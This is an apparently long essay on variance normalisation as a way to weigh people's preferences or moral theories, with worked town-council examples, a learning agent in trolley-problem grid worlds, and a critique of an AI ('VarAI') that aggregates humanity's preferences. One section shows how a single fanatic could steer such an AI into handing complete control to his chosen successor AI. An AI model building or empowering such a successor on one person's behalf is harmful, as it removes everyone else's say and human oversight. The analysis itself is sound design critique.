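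Squaring the distances limits Bob's influence somewhat, because using a hundred times as much of his budget on one option increases its distance only tenfold. MADAM normalisation in effect counts the plain distance, so his whole budget of 100 would allow a distance of 100.

Bob's function is the Bottom-Heavy shape from the test cases. Variance normalisation's correction to range normalisation has no upper limit, although it looked modest with ten options, where the Bottom-Heavy theory's gap was only two-thirds larger than a Bipolar theory's.

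Rescaling limits a utility monster's influence, but it doesn't reduce Bob's, which comes from the shape of his utility function rather than its scale.

### Do ordinary people really have such small gaps?

The threshold of 4N² assumes that everyone else has a two-level preference, and few people do. If good outcomes are rare, an ordinary person also concentrates her budget on a small part of the list, and her gap may be much larger than 2.

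Cederborg claims only that an ordinary person has many options close to her best and many close to her worst. If Steve's best option is a world where many people lead pleasant lives, then slight changes to those people and their circumstances produce many worlds that are nearly as good. The same goes for his worst option. This shows that there are many good options, but not that they make up a large share of all the options.

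A large number of options at Steve's maximum and minimum is enough for Bob to outweigh many people like him. Suppose Steve has k options at his maximum of 1 and k at his minimum of 0. His variance is smallest, and his gap largest, when the remaining options lie halfway between. The variance is then k/(2n), so his gap is at most √(2n/k). Bob's gap is at least √n, so Bob outweighs at least √(k/2) people like Steve, however large n is. For this bound to reach eight billion, k must be about 1.3 × 10²⁰.

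One of Cederborg's examples easily meets that requirement. VarAI might hand over to a successor AI in which every person has a delegate, each delegate has between 0 and 10²⁰ votes, and the votes determine what the successor does. With eight billion people, the number of ways to distribute the votes is about 1 followed by 160 billion zeros. Suppose Steve is happy with any distribution that gives his delegate a majority. His delegate has a majority whenever it has the maximum 10²⁰ votes and no other delegate has more than 10¹⁰, because the others then have at most 8 × 10¹⁹ in total. The number of such distributions is about 1 followed by 80 billion zeros. They are a tiny share of all distributions, but k is still enormous. If Steve has an enemy whose majority would be as bad for him as his own would be good, he has at least as many near-worst options.

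All this treats every design as a separate option with the same weight, an assumption that matters a great deal. Without it, the general formula is more useful. If someone gives the maximum to a class of options with total weight p and the minimum to everything else, her gap is

1/√(p(1 − p)).

Suppose a person likes all the options in one class equally and likes all the others equally less. If the class has weight p, rescaling her utility function to a variance of 1 makes the gap between its two levels 1/√(p(1 − p)). The gap is 2 when p is 1/2 and about 1,000 when p is one in a million. So a person who wants something that only one option in a million provides can match about 500 opponents whose preferences divide the options in half. When two people both want rare things, the one who wants the rarer thing has more influence. If her class has a hundredth of the weight of the other person's,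 her gap is about ten times as large. If the weights are spread smoothly over infinitely many options, a single exact outcome can have a weight of zero. A person who cares only about getting that outcome then has a utility function with zero variance, although he is not indifferent, and no finite multiple of it will have the same variance as everyone else's.

### Vetoes and rival Bobs

The formula is the same if we swap p and 1 − p, so a person who dreads a single option has as much influence as one who wants a single option. Someone in the town who dreads the sundial and likes the other 99 uses equally has a gap of 10.05. She can block the sundial even if five neighbours have it among their favourite fifty. She cannot block it if Bob joins them, because his influence and hers cancel exactly.

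This kind of veto does less harm than Bob's power to impose his favourite. It removes one option in a hundred, and neighbours who wanted the sundial still have 49 other uses they like as much. The veto also gets weaker as it covers more options, and someone who dreads half of them has a gap of only 2.

One person can't veto a class of options with a tiny weight if billions of others want that same class. Suppose ordinary people like only one option in a million, and someone dreads exactly those options. Her gap is 1,000, but each ordinary person also has a gap of 1,000 in the opposite direction, so together they outweigh her.

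Now suppose the town also has Carla, who wants a windmill on the plot and nothing else. The sundial and the windmill start with 10.05 points each, and the library still has at most 10 from the five neighbours. If three of the neighbours have the windmill among their favourite fifty and two have the sundial, the windmill wins by 16.05 to 14.05. The neighbours can influence only whether Bob or Carla wins. If a second person joins Bob in wanting only the sundial, the neighbours lose even that influence, because the sundial starts with 20.10 points and the windmill would get only 20.05 with the support of all five.

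If the list of options is long enough, the method becomes a plurality vote among people who care about only one outcome, however large the population. The outcome with the most such supporters wins, and everyone else's preferences only break ties.

Having many competing Bobs could help ordinary people by giving them more to choose from, but this depends on how common good options are. If half of all options are acceptable to nearly everyone and a thousand Bobs have picked theirs at random, some of the picks will almost certainly be acceptable. If only one option in a billion is acceptable, the chance that any of a million Bobs has picked one is about 0.1%.

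### How strange does Bob have to be?

Cederborg gives no evidence that anyone like Bob exists, but argues that the human population is so large that it contains many types of unusual minds. The definition of Bob is very demanding, though. Utilities are defined by preferences between gambles, so Bob must prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of his exact outcome, with misery otherwise, to a guaranteed world that differs from it by one misplaced pebble. He must also be indifferent between the world with the misplaced pebble and misery for everyone, himself included.

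If he has any ordinary preferences, he loses much of his power. Suppose he gives his chosen outcome 1, half of the other options a small utility ε, and the other half 0. If the list of options is very long, his chosen outcome hardly affects the variance, so his standard deviation is about ε/2. After rescaling, the gap between his chosen outcome and the others is about 2/ε, so he counts for about 1/ε people with two-level preferences. He can outweigh eight billion of them only if ε is below one in eight billion, so he could not take over VarAI alone if he cared about a decent life even a billionth as much as about his grand project.

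This offers little comfort, because influence rises steadily as ε falls. Someone with ε = 1/1000 would give up a decent world for any gamble that gave him more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of the world he really wants and a bad world otherwise. That is an extreme attitude, but people have given up a great deal for causes with poor odds. Each such person counts as much as about a thousand others. If eight million of them, a thousandth of humanity, wanted the same outcome, they would outweigh everyone else combined.

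Real zealots rarely care about every detail of the world. Someone who insists on one religious order for everyone may not care where the rivers run or what people eat for breakfast, so a huge class of options would satisfy him. For ε = 1/1000, he has the full influence of a thousand people only if the weight of this class is well below one in four million. Whether it is that low depends on the measure over options rather than on anything about him.

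A concentrated preference can also reflect a practical need rather than fanaticism. Suppose a resident who uses a wheelchair can get into only one of a hundred proposed buildings, and access is all she cares about. Her utility function is identical to Bob's. If her neighbours are each happy with fifty of the designs, giving her extra weight seems reasonable, and a simple majority vote might have ignored her. Variance normalisation cannot distinguish her from Bob, because it uses only the pattern of each person's utilities.

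### What the others get in return

One could defend Bob's influence as a fair exchange, since nearly all the variance in his utility function comes from the sundial and he leaves every other question to his neighbours. The voting argument supports this defence, because variance normalisation equalises each person's expected gain over all the contests that might arise.

The town's hundred uses make 4,950 possible pairs. Bob cares about the 99 pairs that include the sundial, and his squared utility gap in each is 101.01. A neighbour with a two-level preference cares about 2,500 pairs, and her squared gap in each is 4. Each person's squared gaps therefore add up to 10,000. If the town had to choose between the two uses in every pair, Bob would have a strong influence on 99 of the choices and none on the other 4,851, which his neighbours might accept.

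The neighbours get nothing from the exchange if the town makes one permanent choice from the whole list. The sundial wins, and the 4,851 contests Bob would have left to them never take place. Bob gives up nothing he values in either case, since he is indifferent between all the other uses. The arrangement can therefore be fair only if the neighbours gain something from it, which requires the town to make other decisions.

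Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer to rescale once over all the decisions that might arise, rather than separately for each one, partly so that a decision can have higher stakes for one theory than for another. Over a long series of decisions, this makes it meaningful to exchange influence on some decisions for influence on others. But Cederborg designs his example to have no such series. The only decision that matters to Bob is which successor AI VarAI creates. Every option is worthless to him unless VarAI creates the exact successor he wants and gives it complete control as soon as possible. Once VarAI does that, the successor makes the later decisions.

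The theorem behind the voting argument doesn't cover this case either. It is about the effect of adding a tiny amount of support to everyone else's total, but once n is above 4N², Bob's contribution is larger than the rest of humanity's put together. The equality of expected gains still holds for small additions averaged over all pairs of options, but it no longer describes who controls the outcome.

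Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord do not appear to have published a reply to Cederborg. A commenter on his post did not dispute the calculation about Bob and agreed that such proposals are worth analysing early, but doubted that anyone would give the first powerful AI systems a goal of this kind. The commenter thought an AI that follows instructions would be easier to build, and that developers would rather have it serve their own goals than everyone's. Cederborg answered that an instruction-following AI might come first and still be a step towards one that takes its goal from humanity, possibly because a coalition of governments decided to build it.

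### Are moral theories spared?

Cederborg thinks the problem does not arise when a person uses the method to settle their own uncertainty between moral theories. He gives two reasons. People sometimes want to hurt one another, but a moral theory seldom ranks an outcome higher because another theory ranks it lower. Also, a person deciding what to do considers far fewer actions than an AI could take.

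This is right for rescaling within a single decision. Suppose someone has ten options and 1% credence in a theory on which only one of them is any good. After rescaling, the theory's gap between that option and the others is 3.33, or 0.033 when weighted by her credence. If the rest of her credence goes to theories that also rank options on two levels and all disagree with the first theory, their weighted gaps total at least 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. The 1% theory could outweigh them only if she were considering more than about 39,000 options.

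The broader rescaling that Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer is less safe. It covers every option a person might ever face, weighted by her initial probability of facing it. Suppose that, on one theory, all that matters is never damaging a certain sacred mountain, and that one option in a million would damage it. After rescaling, the gap between damaging the mountain and leaving it alone is 1,000 on this theory. With 1% credence, the theory contributes 10 to any decision about a mine on the mountain. The theories that favour the mine share the other 99% and contribute 1.98 if the choice is between their best and worst levels. She therefore has to leave the mountain alone, even though she is 99% sure that this is a mistake.

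Variance normalisation restrains the "fanatical" theories that worried Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, because a theory with enormous stakes everywhere also has an enormous standard deviation. It doesn't restrain the mountain theory in this way, because that theory has stakes almost nowhere.

Still, the mountain theory's dominance is easier to accept than Bob's. A person makes many decisions, and the theory affects almost none of them, so the defence of a fair exchange has some force here. She can also examine the theory and lower her credence in it. If she lowers it to 0.1%, the theory's contribution falls to 1 and the mine goes ahead. VarAI's designers could not reduce Bob's weight in this way without abandoning the aim of giving each person equal say.

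## How does the list of options change the result?

Bob's gap grows roughly with the square root of the number of options, so anyone who can lengthen the list can change how much weight his preferences get. This effect can settle a dispute between three people over just fourteen options, even if none of them is a fanatic.

### Padding the list

Ann wants option A and finds the other thirteen options equally worthless. Ben and Cat both like the same seven options equally, including B, and dislike the other seven equally, including A. After variance normalisation, Ann's gap between A and any other option is 14/√13 ≈ 3.88, while Ben and Cat each have a gap of 2 between the options they like and those they dislike. B therefore beats A by 4 to 3.88.

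Someone then adds two options. One is a near-copy of B, which Ben and Cat like as much as B itself. The other is a near-copy of an option that all three dislike. Ann finds both worthless. Ben and Cat now like eight options out of sixteen, so their gaps are still 2, but Ann's has grown to 16/√15 = 4.13, and A wins by 4.13 to 4. All three still feel about A and B exactly as they did before. (Adding only one of the two new options produces a tie.)

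Padding the list can also work against Ann. If someone adds a copy of A to the original fourteen options, and Ann likes it just as much, she has two favourites among fifteen options and her gap falls to 2.94. B then wins by 4.01 to 2.94. Ann's opponents can therefore reduce her influence by adding options she likes, and her friends can increase it by adding options she has no use for.

The method lacks a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. As Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) define it in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, if a method chooses A over B, adding another option and changing nothing else may make it choose the new option but should not make it choose B. They connect the failure with Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem. As they state the theorem, any deterministic voting system that has this property and respects unanimous preferences must be a dictatorship.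 *Intertheoretic utility comparison* likewise concludes that every normalisation lacks the property unless it ignores unanimous preferences or makes one utility function a dictator.

Under range normalisation, adding an option changes a person's units only if it is better than their best existing option or worse than their worst. Adding a copy of an existing option therefore never changes anyone's units. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, copies can affect all the other rules it considers, including variance normalisation.

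The failure occurs because these rules recalculate everyone's unit whenever the list of options changes. If a town fixed each resident's unit once and kept it, adding an option would not change the totals of the old ones. Arrow's theorem does not rule this out, since it concerns methods that have no common unit to start from.

### Rescaling once instead of every time

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* uses Sen's terms "narrow" and "broad" to distinguish which options the rescaling covers. Narrow normalisation rescales utilities separately for each decision, using only the options available in it. Broad normalisation rescales them once, over all the decisions that might arise, and keeps the resulting units.

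Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer broad rules, partly because every narrow rule can recommend choices that form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Their proof uses three options and three moral theories.

| Option | R (credence 0.4) | S (credence 0.3) | T (credence 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When only two options are available, each theory has a single gap in utility between them, and a narrow rule makes these gaps the same size for every theory. The option favoured by more than half the credence therefore wins, whichever statistic the rule equalises. B beats A by 0.7 to 0.3, with the support of theories R and T. C beats B by 0.7 to 0.3, with the support of R and S. A beats C by 0.6 to 0.4, because only R favours C. Under the rule, the decision-maker's pairwise choices should therefore form a cycle.

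The proof also works for a hundred residents who divide 40, 30 and 30. If A, B and C are buildings, a council that rescales utilities at each meeting could vote to replace A with B, then B with C, then C with A. It would pay for three demolitions and have building A again.

Rescaling once over all three options removes the circle. Each theory's values are 0, 1 and 2 in some order, so the variances are already equal, and the weighted totals are 0.9 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.1 for C. C now beats A because R's gap between them is twice as large as S's or T's. Rescaling over A and C alone had made those gaps equal.

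Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord count the circle as a reason against narrow rules, though not necessarily a decisive one. They put more weight on their other reason, that broad rules allow the stakes of a decision to differ between theories.

Broad normalisation can be done in two ways. Sepielli suggested taking the variance over a single list of every conceivable option. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord object that on many moral views the value of an option depends on what else is available, so an option has no single value to use in such a list. They would instead take the variance within each set of options the decision-maker might face, then average these variances, weighting each by the probability of its set.

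The two versions can differ a great deal. Suppose a resident will face one of two equally likely decisions. Her options are worth 0 and 1 in a year with a flood, and 10 and 11 in a year without one. The variance within each decision is 0.25, so her standard deviation is 0.5. If we pool the four values, their variance is 25.25 and her standard deviation is 5.02. Pooling would leave her with a tenth of the influence of a neighbour whose options are worth 0 and 1 in both years, because nearly all of her pooled variance comes from the weather, which nobody is voting on.

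Broad normalisation is very hard to apply. To weigh Ursula's preference for the library correctly, the town would have to know roughly how the gap between library and pool compares with the gaps in every other decision that might come up, from school closures to evacuation in a war. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord admit that people will often have very little idea of this, and that a narrow rule is much easier to use. They reply that they are offering a criterion of what is correct, not a rule to follow in practice. That distinction is reasonable in moral philosophy, but a council or the designer of an AI needs a procedure. If they approximate the broad rule using whatever list of options is at hand, they are in effect using the narrow rule, and their choices can go in circles.

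### How much weight should each option have?

If the calculation covers decisions that may never arise, it needs a measure that also covers the options in those decisions. A natural measure is the decision-maker's current estimate of how likely she is to face each option, but that estimate changes as she acts and learns, which changes the units of the rescaled utility functions.

Suppose someone gives some credence to a theory that forbids lying and is indifferent to everything else. While she works as a gardener, lies make up 1% of the options she expects to have, so the theory's rescaled gap between lying and not lying is 1/√(0.01 × 0.99) = 10.05. If she becomes a spy and the share rises to 10%, the gap falls to 3.33. The prohibition loses two-thirds of its weight, although she has learned nothing about whether lying is wrong. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord point out that she may also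 have to choose an option knowing that, once she has chosen it, she will wish she had chosen another.

They propose to use her fundamental prior instead, meaning the probabilities she would assign before taking any evidence into account. This prior stays the same when she changes jobs. If probabilities are a matter of personal opinion, her prior is a psychological fact about her, and if reason constrains them, there are facts about what it should be. But hardly anyone could report such a prior, and errors in small weights matter a lot. If the probability guessed for a rare option is a hundred times too low, someone who cares only about that option becomes ten times too influential.

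Giving every option equal weight means the weights don't depend on anyone's state of mind. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord assume equal weights in the geometric argument, where they treat the options on a finite list symmetrically. But the result then depends on how finely someone has divided the options. In the town's original choice, the library beat the pool by 3.630 to 3.251. Suppose the council lists the library four times, in four colours that neither Ursula nor Victor cares about. Ursula's utilities are now 0, 1, 3, 3, 3 and 3, with a standard deviation of 1.213. Victor's are 0, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.577. The pool gets 0.824 + 3.464 = 4.288 and each library gets 2.472 + 1.732 = 4.204, so the pool wins.

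Adding the extra libraries hurts the original library because Victor's utility for each extra one equals his mean. They add nothing to the sum of his squared distances from the mean, so his variance shrinks and rescaling gives his remaining preferences more weight. Ursula's standard deviation hardly changes.

The council could count two options separately only if somebody prefers one to the other. The library would then win again, but if Ursula developed even faint preferences among the four colours, the four libraries would again count as four options and the pool would win. To prevent this, the council needs a rule for how different two options must be to count separately, which amounts to choosing a measure. If the list is infinite, the options cannot all have equal weight, because infinitely many equal positive weights cannot add up to 1.

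In a comment on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a reader argued that a usable method should work from a random sample of options, because nobody can go through every action or policy open to a powerful agent. The reader thought some form of variance was probably the best choice for this purpose. A sample gives a fair estimate of most people's variance, but not of Bob's. If his favourite outcome has a weight of one in a million, a sample of 10,000 options misses it 99% of the time, and he seems to be indifferent to everything. If the sample happens to include it once, his gap comes out at about 100 instead of the true 1,000.

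### Whose probabilities?

When the functions belong to different people, everyone's variance has to be calculated using the same measure. But people disagree about what is likely, and they may have disagreed before seeing any evidence. A referee raised this objection to Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, who replied that adding up the preferences of people who disagree about probabilities already requires a single set of probabilities, so variance normalisation creates no additional problem.

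The argument relies on a result credited to John Broome, which the following example illustrates. Nora and Omar can have a café, which each values at 0.8, or they can dig. If they strike rock, they will build a library, worth 1 to Nora and 0 to Omar. If they strike clay, they will build a pool, worth 0 to Nora and 1 to Omar. Nora is 90% sure of rock and Omar is 90% sure of clay, so both expect 0.9 from digging and prefer it to the café. But digging produces a combined utility of 1 whatever they strike, and the café produces 1.6. A council that adds their utilities must therefore choose the café, whatever single probability of rock it uses, even though both of them prefer to dig.

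Adding utilities does therefore require shared probabilities, but variance normalisation also uses probabilities to set how much each person counts. In Nora and Omar's case, the probabilities only forecast what digging will bring about, and a test drill could settle the matter. When the measure over options is a fundamental prior, it excludes the evidence that might bring people to agree. People also have an interest in which prior is chosen. If A has a weight of 1/14, Ann's gap is 3.88, but if it has a weight of 1/5, her gap is only 2.5. She gains from a prior that makes what she wants improbable, while Ben and Cat gain from one that makes it more probable.

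### Outcomes or policies?

People who agree on all the probabilities may still disagree about what counts as an option. VarAI's options could be ways the world might turn out or policies, which are complete plans for what to do in every situation. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* uses policies because they are what an agent controls. Each policy gets the utility that a person expects if the agent follows it. Each person's variance is the variance of these utilities across policies, with either equal weights or weights that might depend on how complex a policy is.

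Suppose the council first decides whether to build on the plot. If it builds, it makes ten more yes-or-no decisions about the building. The possible outcomes are 1,024 buildings and the bare plot, or 1,025 in total. If the outcomes have equal weight, a resident who cares only about keeping the plot bare has a rescaled gap of 1,025/√1,024 = 32.03 between the bare plot and any building. But half of all policies begin with the decision not to build, so if the policies have equal weight, her gap is 2. Switching from outcomes to policies reduces her influence by about 94%, even though her preferences haven't changed.

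Policies make some sense here, since a bare plot is easy to bring about and her preference for it is hardly a demand for something rare. But they also cause a problem. Suppose the agent will learn which of several worlds it is in before it acts, and two worlds differ only in a detail nobody cares about, such as whether the light of a distant star is slightly redder. We would expect to be able to treat them as one world. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* shows that range, max-mean and mean-min normalisation allow this, while variance and MD normalisation do not.

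Suppose the agent will face either a dry year or a wet year, each with probability 1/2, and will have two choices in either case. Dora cares only about the choice in a dry year, and Wes only about the choice in a wet year. Each values the better choice at 1 and the worse at 0. Of the four possible policies, two are worth 1/2 to Dora and two are worth 0, so her standard deviation is 1/4. Wes's is also 1/4.

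Suppose wet years are divided into two equally likely types according to the colour of the star. A policy may respond to the colour, so there are eight policies. For Wes, two are worth 1/2, four are worth 1/4 and two are worth 0, so his utilities have a standard deviation of 0.177. His rescaled utilities grow by 41% while Dora's stay the same. Dividing wet years into a hundred types would make his rescaled utilities ten times as large as they were before the division.

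The range stays the same because the best and worst policies still lead to the same results. The variance shrinks because policies that choose well under a red star and badly under a blue one have utilities near the middle of the range. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* calls this a big worry because it means nobody can simplify the problem by leaving out facts everyone considers irrelevant.

### When the variance is infinite

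Some utility functions can't be rescaled this way because they have no finite variance. For example, suppose there are infinitely many options, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and option k has weight 3/4ᵏ and utility 2ᵏ. The weights add up to 1, and the average utility is 3 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 3. But each option adds 3/4ᵏ × 4ᵏ = 3 to the average of the squared utilities, so that average is infinite, and so is the variance.

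Dividing by an ever larger standard deviation shrinks the function towards zero. A person with these preferences would lose all influence, just like somebody who is indifferent, although she has stronger preferences than anyone. Cutting off the series does not help much, because her influence then depends on where it is cut. Her standard deviation is about 17 with the first hundred options and about 173 with the first ten thousand.

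Total utilitarianism can take this form if there is no limit to how many people might live and the probability of very large populations falls slowly enough. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord exclude such cases by requiring the average gains in their definition of fairness to be finite for every theory. One could require utility functions to have upper and lower bounds, but that would exclude total utilitarianism as most people understand it. MD and MADAM normalisation work for this series because they average unsquared distances and the average utility is finite, but they fail for functions that grow faster.

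### A learning agent that needed a measure

Ecoffet and Lehman had to settle these questions in 2020 to write a program that applied variance normalisation to reinforcement learning, in which a software agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. They divided the agent's credence between moral theories, each with its own reward, and had it act in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. In these worlds, a runaway trolley is about to hit X people, and the agent can divert it towards one bystander.

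For each theory, a neural network learned to estimate the total future reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s. The estimate assumed that the agent would afterwards follow the compromise between the theories, since no theory could count on getting its way later. Ecoffet and Lehman then divided each theory's estimates by its standard deviation, weighted them by credence, and had the agent take the action with the highest sum. They defined the variance for a theory as

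σ² = average over situations s of [(1/k) Σ (Q(s, a) − μ(s))²],

where k is the number of available actions and μ(s) is the theory's average over them. So actions within a situation have equal weight, and situations have weight according to how often the agent meets them under its current policy. This is a broad rule, but it covers only the agent's own path.

The formula can be derived from a scheme in which every theory has the same voting budget. If a vote of size v uses up v² of the budget, votes must reflect the theory's true preferences, and the sequence of situations is fixed, then using the whole budget is equivalent to dividing the theory's utilities by their standard deviation, σ.

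In the basic problem, the method worked as hoped. The more people stood on the track, the less credence in utilitarianism the agent needed before it pulled the switch. In another version of the problem, the agent could also push a large man in front of the trolley or divert the trolley towards two people. When its credences were fairly even, it chose to divert the trolley towards the two people, which neither theory ranked first. When theories could instead spend their vote budgets freely, the agent never chose that compromise, apart from minor artefacts.

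Then they added a button that harms a great many people. The scores were as follows.

| Theory | Divert the trolley | Do nothing | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X | −300 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

Neither theory favours doomsday, and the agent never chose it. But the agent now did nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley. Adding the button increases the variance of utilitarianism much more than that of deontology, so rescaling further shrinks the utilitarian preference for saving people on the track.

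The effect can be large even within a single decision. With five people on the track and no button, diverting the trolley wins if utilitarianism has more than 50% credence. With the button, the standard deviations are 140 for utilitarianism and 4.50 for deontology. The utilitarian gap between diverting and doing nothing becomes 4/140 = 0.029, and the deontological gap becomes 1/4.50 = 0.222, so diverting beats doing nothing only if utilitarianism has more than about 89% credence.

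Deleting options that every theory rejects would solve this case. Ecoffet and Lehman note that it would not solve the general problem, because a third theory with a tiny credence might favour doomsday, and the button would then have to go back on the list. They suggest leaving out actions that the agent's current policy never takes, but do not test this.

Under Ecoffet and Lehman's choice of measure, the variances depend on the agent's policy, so adopting the recommended policy can also change the recommendation. They describe an agent that must turn left or right, with 50% credence in each of two theories. The first assigns 100 to right and 0 to left, and the second reverses these values. After either turn, the agent faces a minor choice on which the theories agree, but the stakes are higher under the theory that favoured the turn. If the agent's policy is to go left, the variances are 1,252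 for the first theory and 1,300 for the second. The first theory's preferences shrink slightly less, so the agent should go right. Once its policy is to go right, the variances swap and it should go left. Tossing a coin would be stable, and they outline an algorithm that they expect would learn to do so.

They never saw this cycle in their experiments, which were small. They set the scores by hand and trained each version of the agent once. But the doomsday effect follows from the arithmetic, so more training would not remove it.

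Later work on machine ethics that cites the study has mostly avoided choosing a measure. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) rank moral theories, with ties allowed, instead of giving them credences. Their planner favors actions that are unlikely to lead to an outcome where, by some theory, a better choice was foreseeable. This requires no common scale, but it judges each action against the alternatives, so the list of options still affects the result. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) keep the credences and adjust them for each action, for instance lowering the credence in utilitarianism where a robot cannot predict the consequences. They find that a broad class of methods can then violate even the weak Pareto principle, which requires respecting unanimous preferences.

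Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, reject normalisation as a way to handle theories with enormous stakes. In their example, a firefighting robot can enter a room on the left, where it expects to save two people, or one on the right, where it is certain to save one. The left and right rooms score −1 and −2 under utilitarianism, and −10,000 and −1,000 under deontology. With only 1% credence in deontology, the weighted sums are −100.99 for the left and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right. Szabo and colleagues would replace the sum with a weighted median, or with an average that leaves out the most extreme scores. With the median, the robot goes left. The median and the plain sum both satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives here, since adding a third room would not change the scores of the other two. This is because Szabo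 and colleagues assume that the theories' scores are already on a common scale, which is what normalisation was supposed to provide.

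## What happens to differences in how much people care?

In the firefighting example, the two rooms differ by 1 point under utilitarianism and by 9,000 under deontology. Variance normalisation would make those gaps equal. This is desirable if the 9,000 reflects only fanaticism. But when the utility functions belong to people, it can erase real differences in how much they care.

Suppose we can measure everyone's preferences on one common scale. On that scale, the bare plot, the pool and the library are worth 0, 1 and 3 to Ursula. They are worth 0, 0.001 and 0.003 to Hugo, who ranks them as she does but hardly minds which one the town chooses. Hugo's standard deviation is a thousandth of Ursula's, so after rescaling his utilities are identical to hers. He would have the same influence however little he cared, and it would drop to zero only if he were completely indifferent. A survey that mistook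 a resident's complete indifference for a very faint preference would therefore give her full influence when she should have none.

### One decision and a hundred

Suppose the council is deciding whether to close a road at night. Greta depends on carers who use the road and would lose 100 units if it closed. Three neighbours would each gain 1 unit from the quiet. Under the plain sum, the road stays open by 100 to 3. If the council uses narrow normalisation, it rescales each person's utilities over this decision alone. With only two options, the gap between them becomes 2 standard deviations for everyone, so the method is a majority vote and the council closes the road by 6 to 2.

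Broad normalisation restores part of what Greta loses. Suppose the residents expect a hundred equally likely yes-or-no decisions. Greta has a stake of 100 in the one about the road and a stake of 1 in each of the others, while her neighbours have a stake of 1 in all of them. A yes-or-no decision with a stake of g has a variance of g²/4, so the average of Greta's variances is

(99 × 1² + 100²) / (4 × 100) = 25.25,

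and her standard deviation is 5.02. Each neighbour's is 0.5. Compared with theirs, her stakes shrink by a factor of about 10. She counts for about ten neighbours in the road decision, which is enough to defeat the three who want quiet, and for a tenth of a neighbour in each of the other ninety-nine.

The table shows how her influence changes with the size of her stake in the road. The unit is the influence of one neighbour.

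| Greta's stake in the road | Her weight in that decision | Her weight in each other decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 7.09 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 9.95 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 10.00 | 0.001 |

A stake of 2 gets a weight of almost 2, but the weight in a single decision can never exceed 10, the square root of the number of decisions. Even if closing the road would kill Greta, eleven mildly irritated neighbours could outvote her. The arithmetic that made Bob so powerful gives her more protection if such a crisis is rarer. If it came up once in 10,000 decisions, the ceiling would be 100, and a stake of 100 would give her a weight of about 71.

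Broad normalisation doesn't help a person who has more at stake in every decision. Lena has a chronic illness, and every council decision matters ten times as much to her as to anyone else. Her standard deviation is also ten times as large, so after rescaling her preferences count only as much as one neighbour's. If the same three people opposed her in a hundred decisions, they would win each time, and she would lose 1,000 units while they gained 300 between them.

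Replacing the variance with the range or the average difference would not help Lena. A normalisation has to cancel changes of unit, and multiplying a utility function by 10 is one. So any rule that sets a person's unit from their own preferences over the options will treat Lena like her neighbours.

### Is this a fault?

The answer depends on whether the rescaling is meant to describe how people's utilities really compare, correct them for fairness, or supply a scale where none exists.

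If equal variance is meant to describe how strong people's preferences really are, Lena's case is impossible, because her preferences and her neighbours' would have to be equally strong. This is hard to believe even for the same person at two different times. Suppose someone recovers from a depression and comes to care ten times as much about everything, while her rankings and the ratios between her utility gaps stay the same. On this reading, equal variance implies that she cares no more than before.

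The description would also change with the list of options. When the council listed the library in four colours, Victor's standard deviation fell far more than Ursula's, although nobody's feelings had changed. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord accept that a normalisation meant to describe how moral theories really compare should stay the same in every decision, and narrow normalisation does not meet that requirement.

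If the aim is fairness, the usual example is the utility monster, associated with the philosopher Robert Nozick. If the monster has a stake of 1,000 in every decision and 900 other residents each have a stake of 1, then without rescaling the monster gets its way even when all the others oppose it. After rescaling, it has one share of influence out of 901.

But variance normalisation cuts Lena's stakes from 10 to 1 as well as the monster's from 1,000 to 1. If the council knows enough to recognise a monster, it could instead cap everyone's stakes at 20 times the usual size, which would restrain the monster and leave Lena's stakes unchanged. The monster alone therefore does not justify making everyone's stakes equal. That also requires the view that influence over common decisions should not depend on need or intensity at all, which many people do hold about votes.

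If the aim is to supply a missing scale for comparing people, there is no fact that Lena has ten times as much at stake as her neighbours, so the complaint on her behalf has no content. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord mention that range voting, in which voters score the options on a fixed scale, can also be understood as supplying a missing scale.

Greta can still object that narrow normalisation discards the fact that the road matters a hundred times as much to her as the next decision. That ratio compares two gaps within her own utility function, and her choices between gambles give it a meaning. Broad normalisation keeps the ratio and discards only comparisons between people. Someone who denies that such comparisons exist should therefore not mind losing them, but still has reason to reject narrow normalisation.

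*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin 1994) adapts a theorem of Sen's to show that Arrow's result still holds when people's utilities come from their preferences over gambles. A rule that ignores how people's stakes compare must therefore make one person a dictator, override unanimous preferences, or let its choice between two options depend on what other options there are.

### Can anyone compare the strength of two people's preferences?

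In a 1995 article, the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that if utility is a number representing how strongly a person prefers things, the zero-one rule is the only possible way to compare utility between people. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply in a footnote that this is clearly false, since utility functions can equally be put on a common scale by their variance or by their average differences.

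Hausman was not recommending the zero-one rule. His target was the theory that a person's well-being consists in the satisfaction of her preferences. On that theory, as a machine-written summary posted under the article's own title, *the impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, explains, a preference is satisfied when the world is as the person prefers, whether or not she feels any satisfaction. (Hausman told the person who posted the summary that he thought it accurate.)

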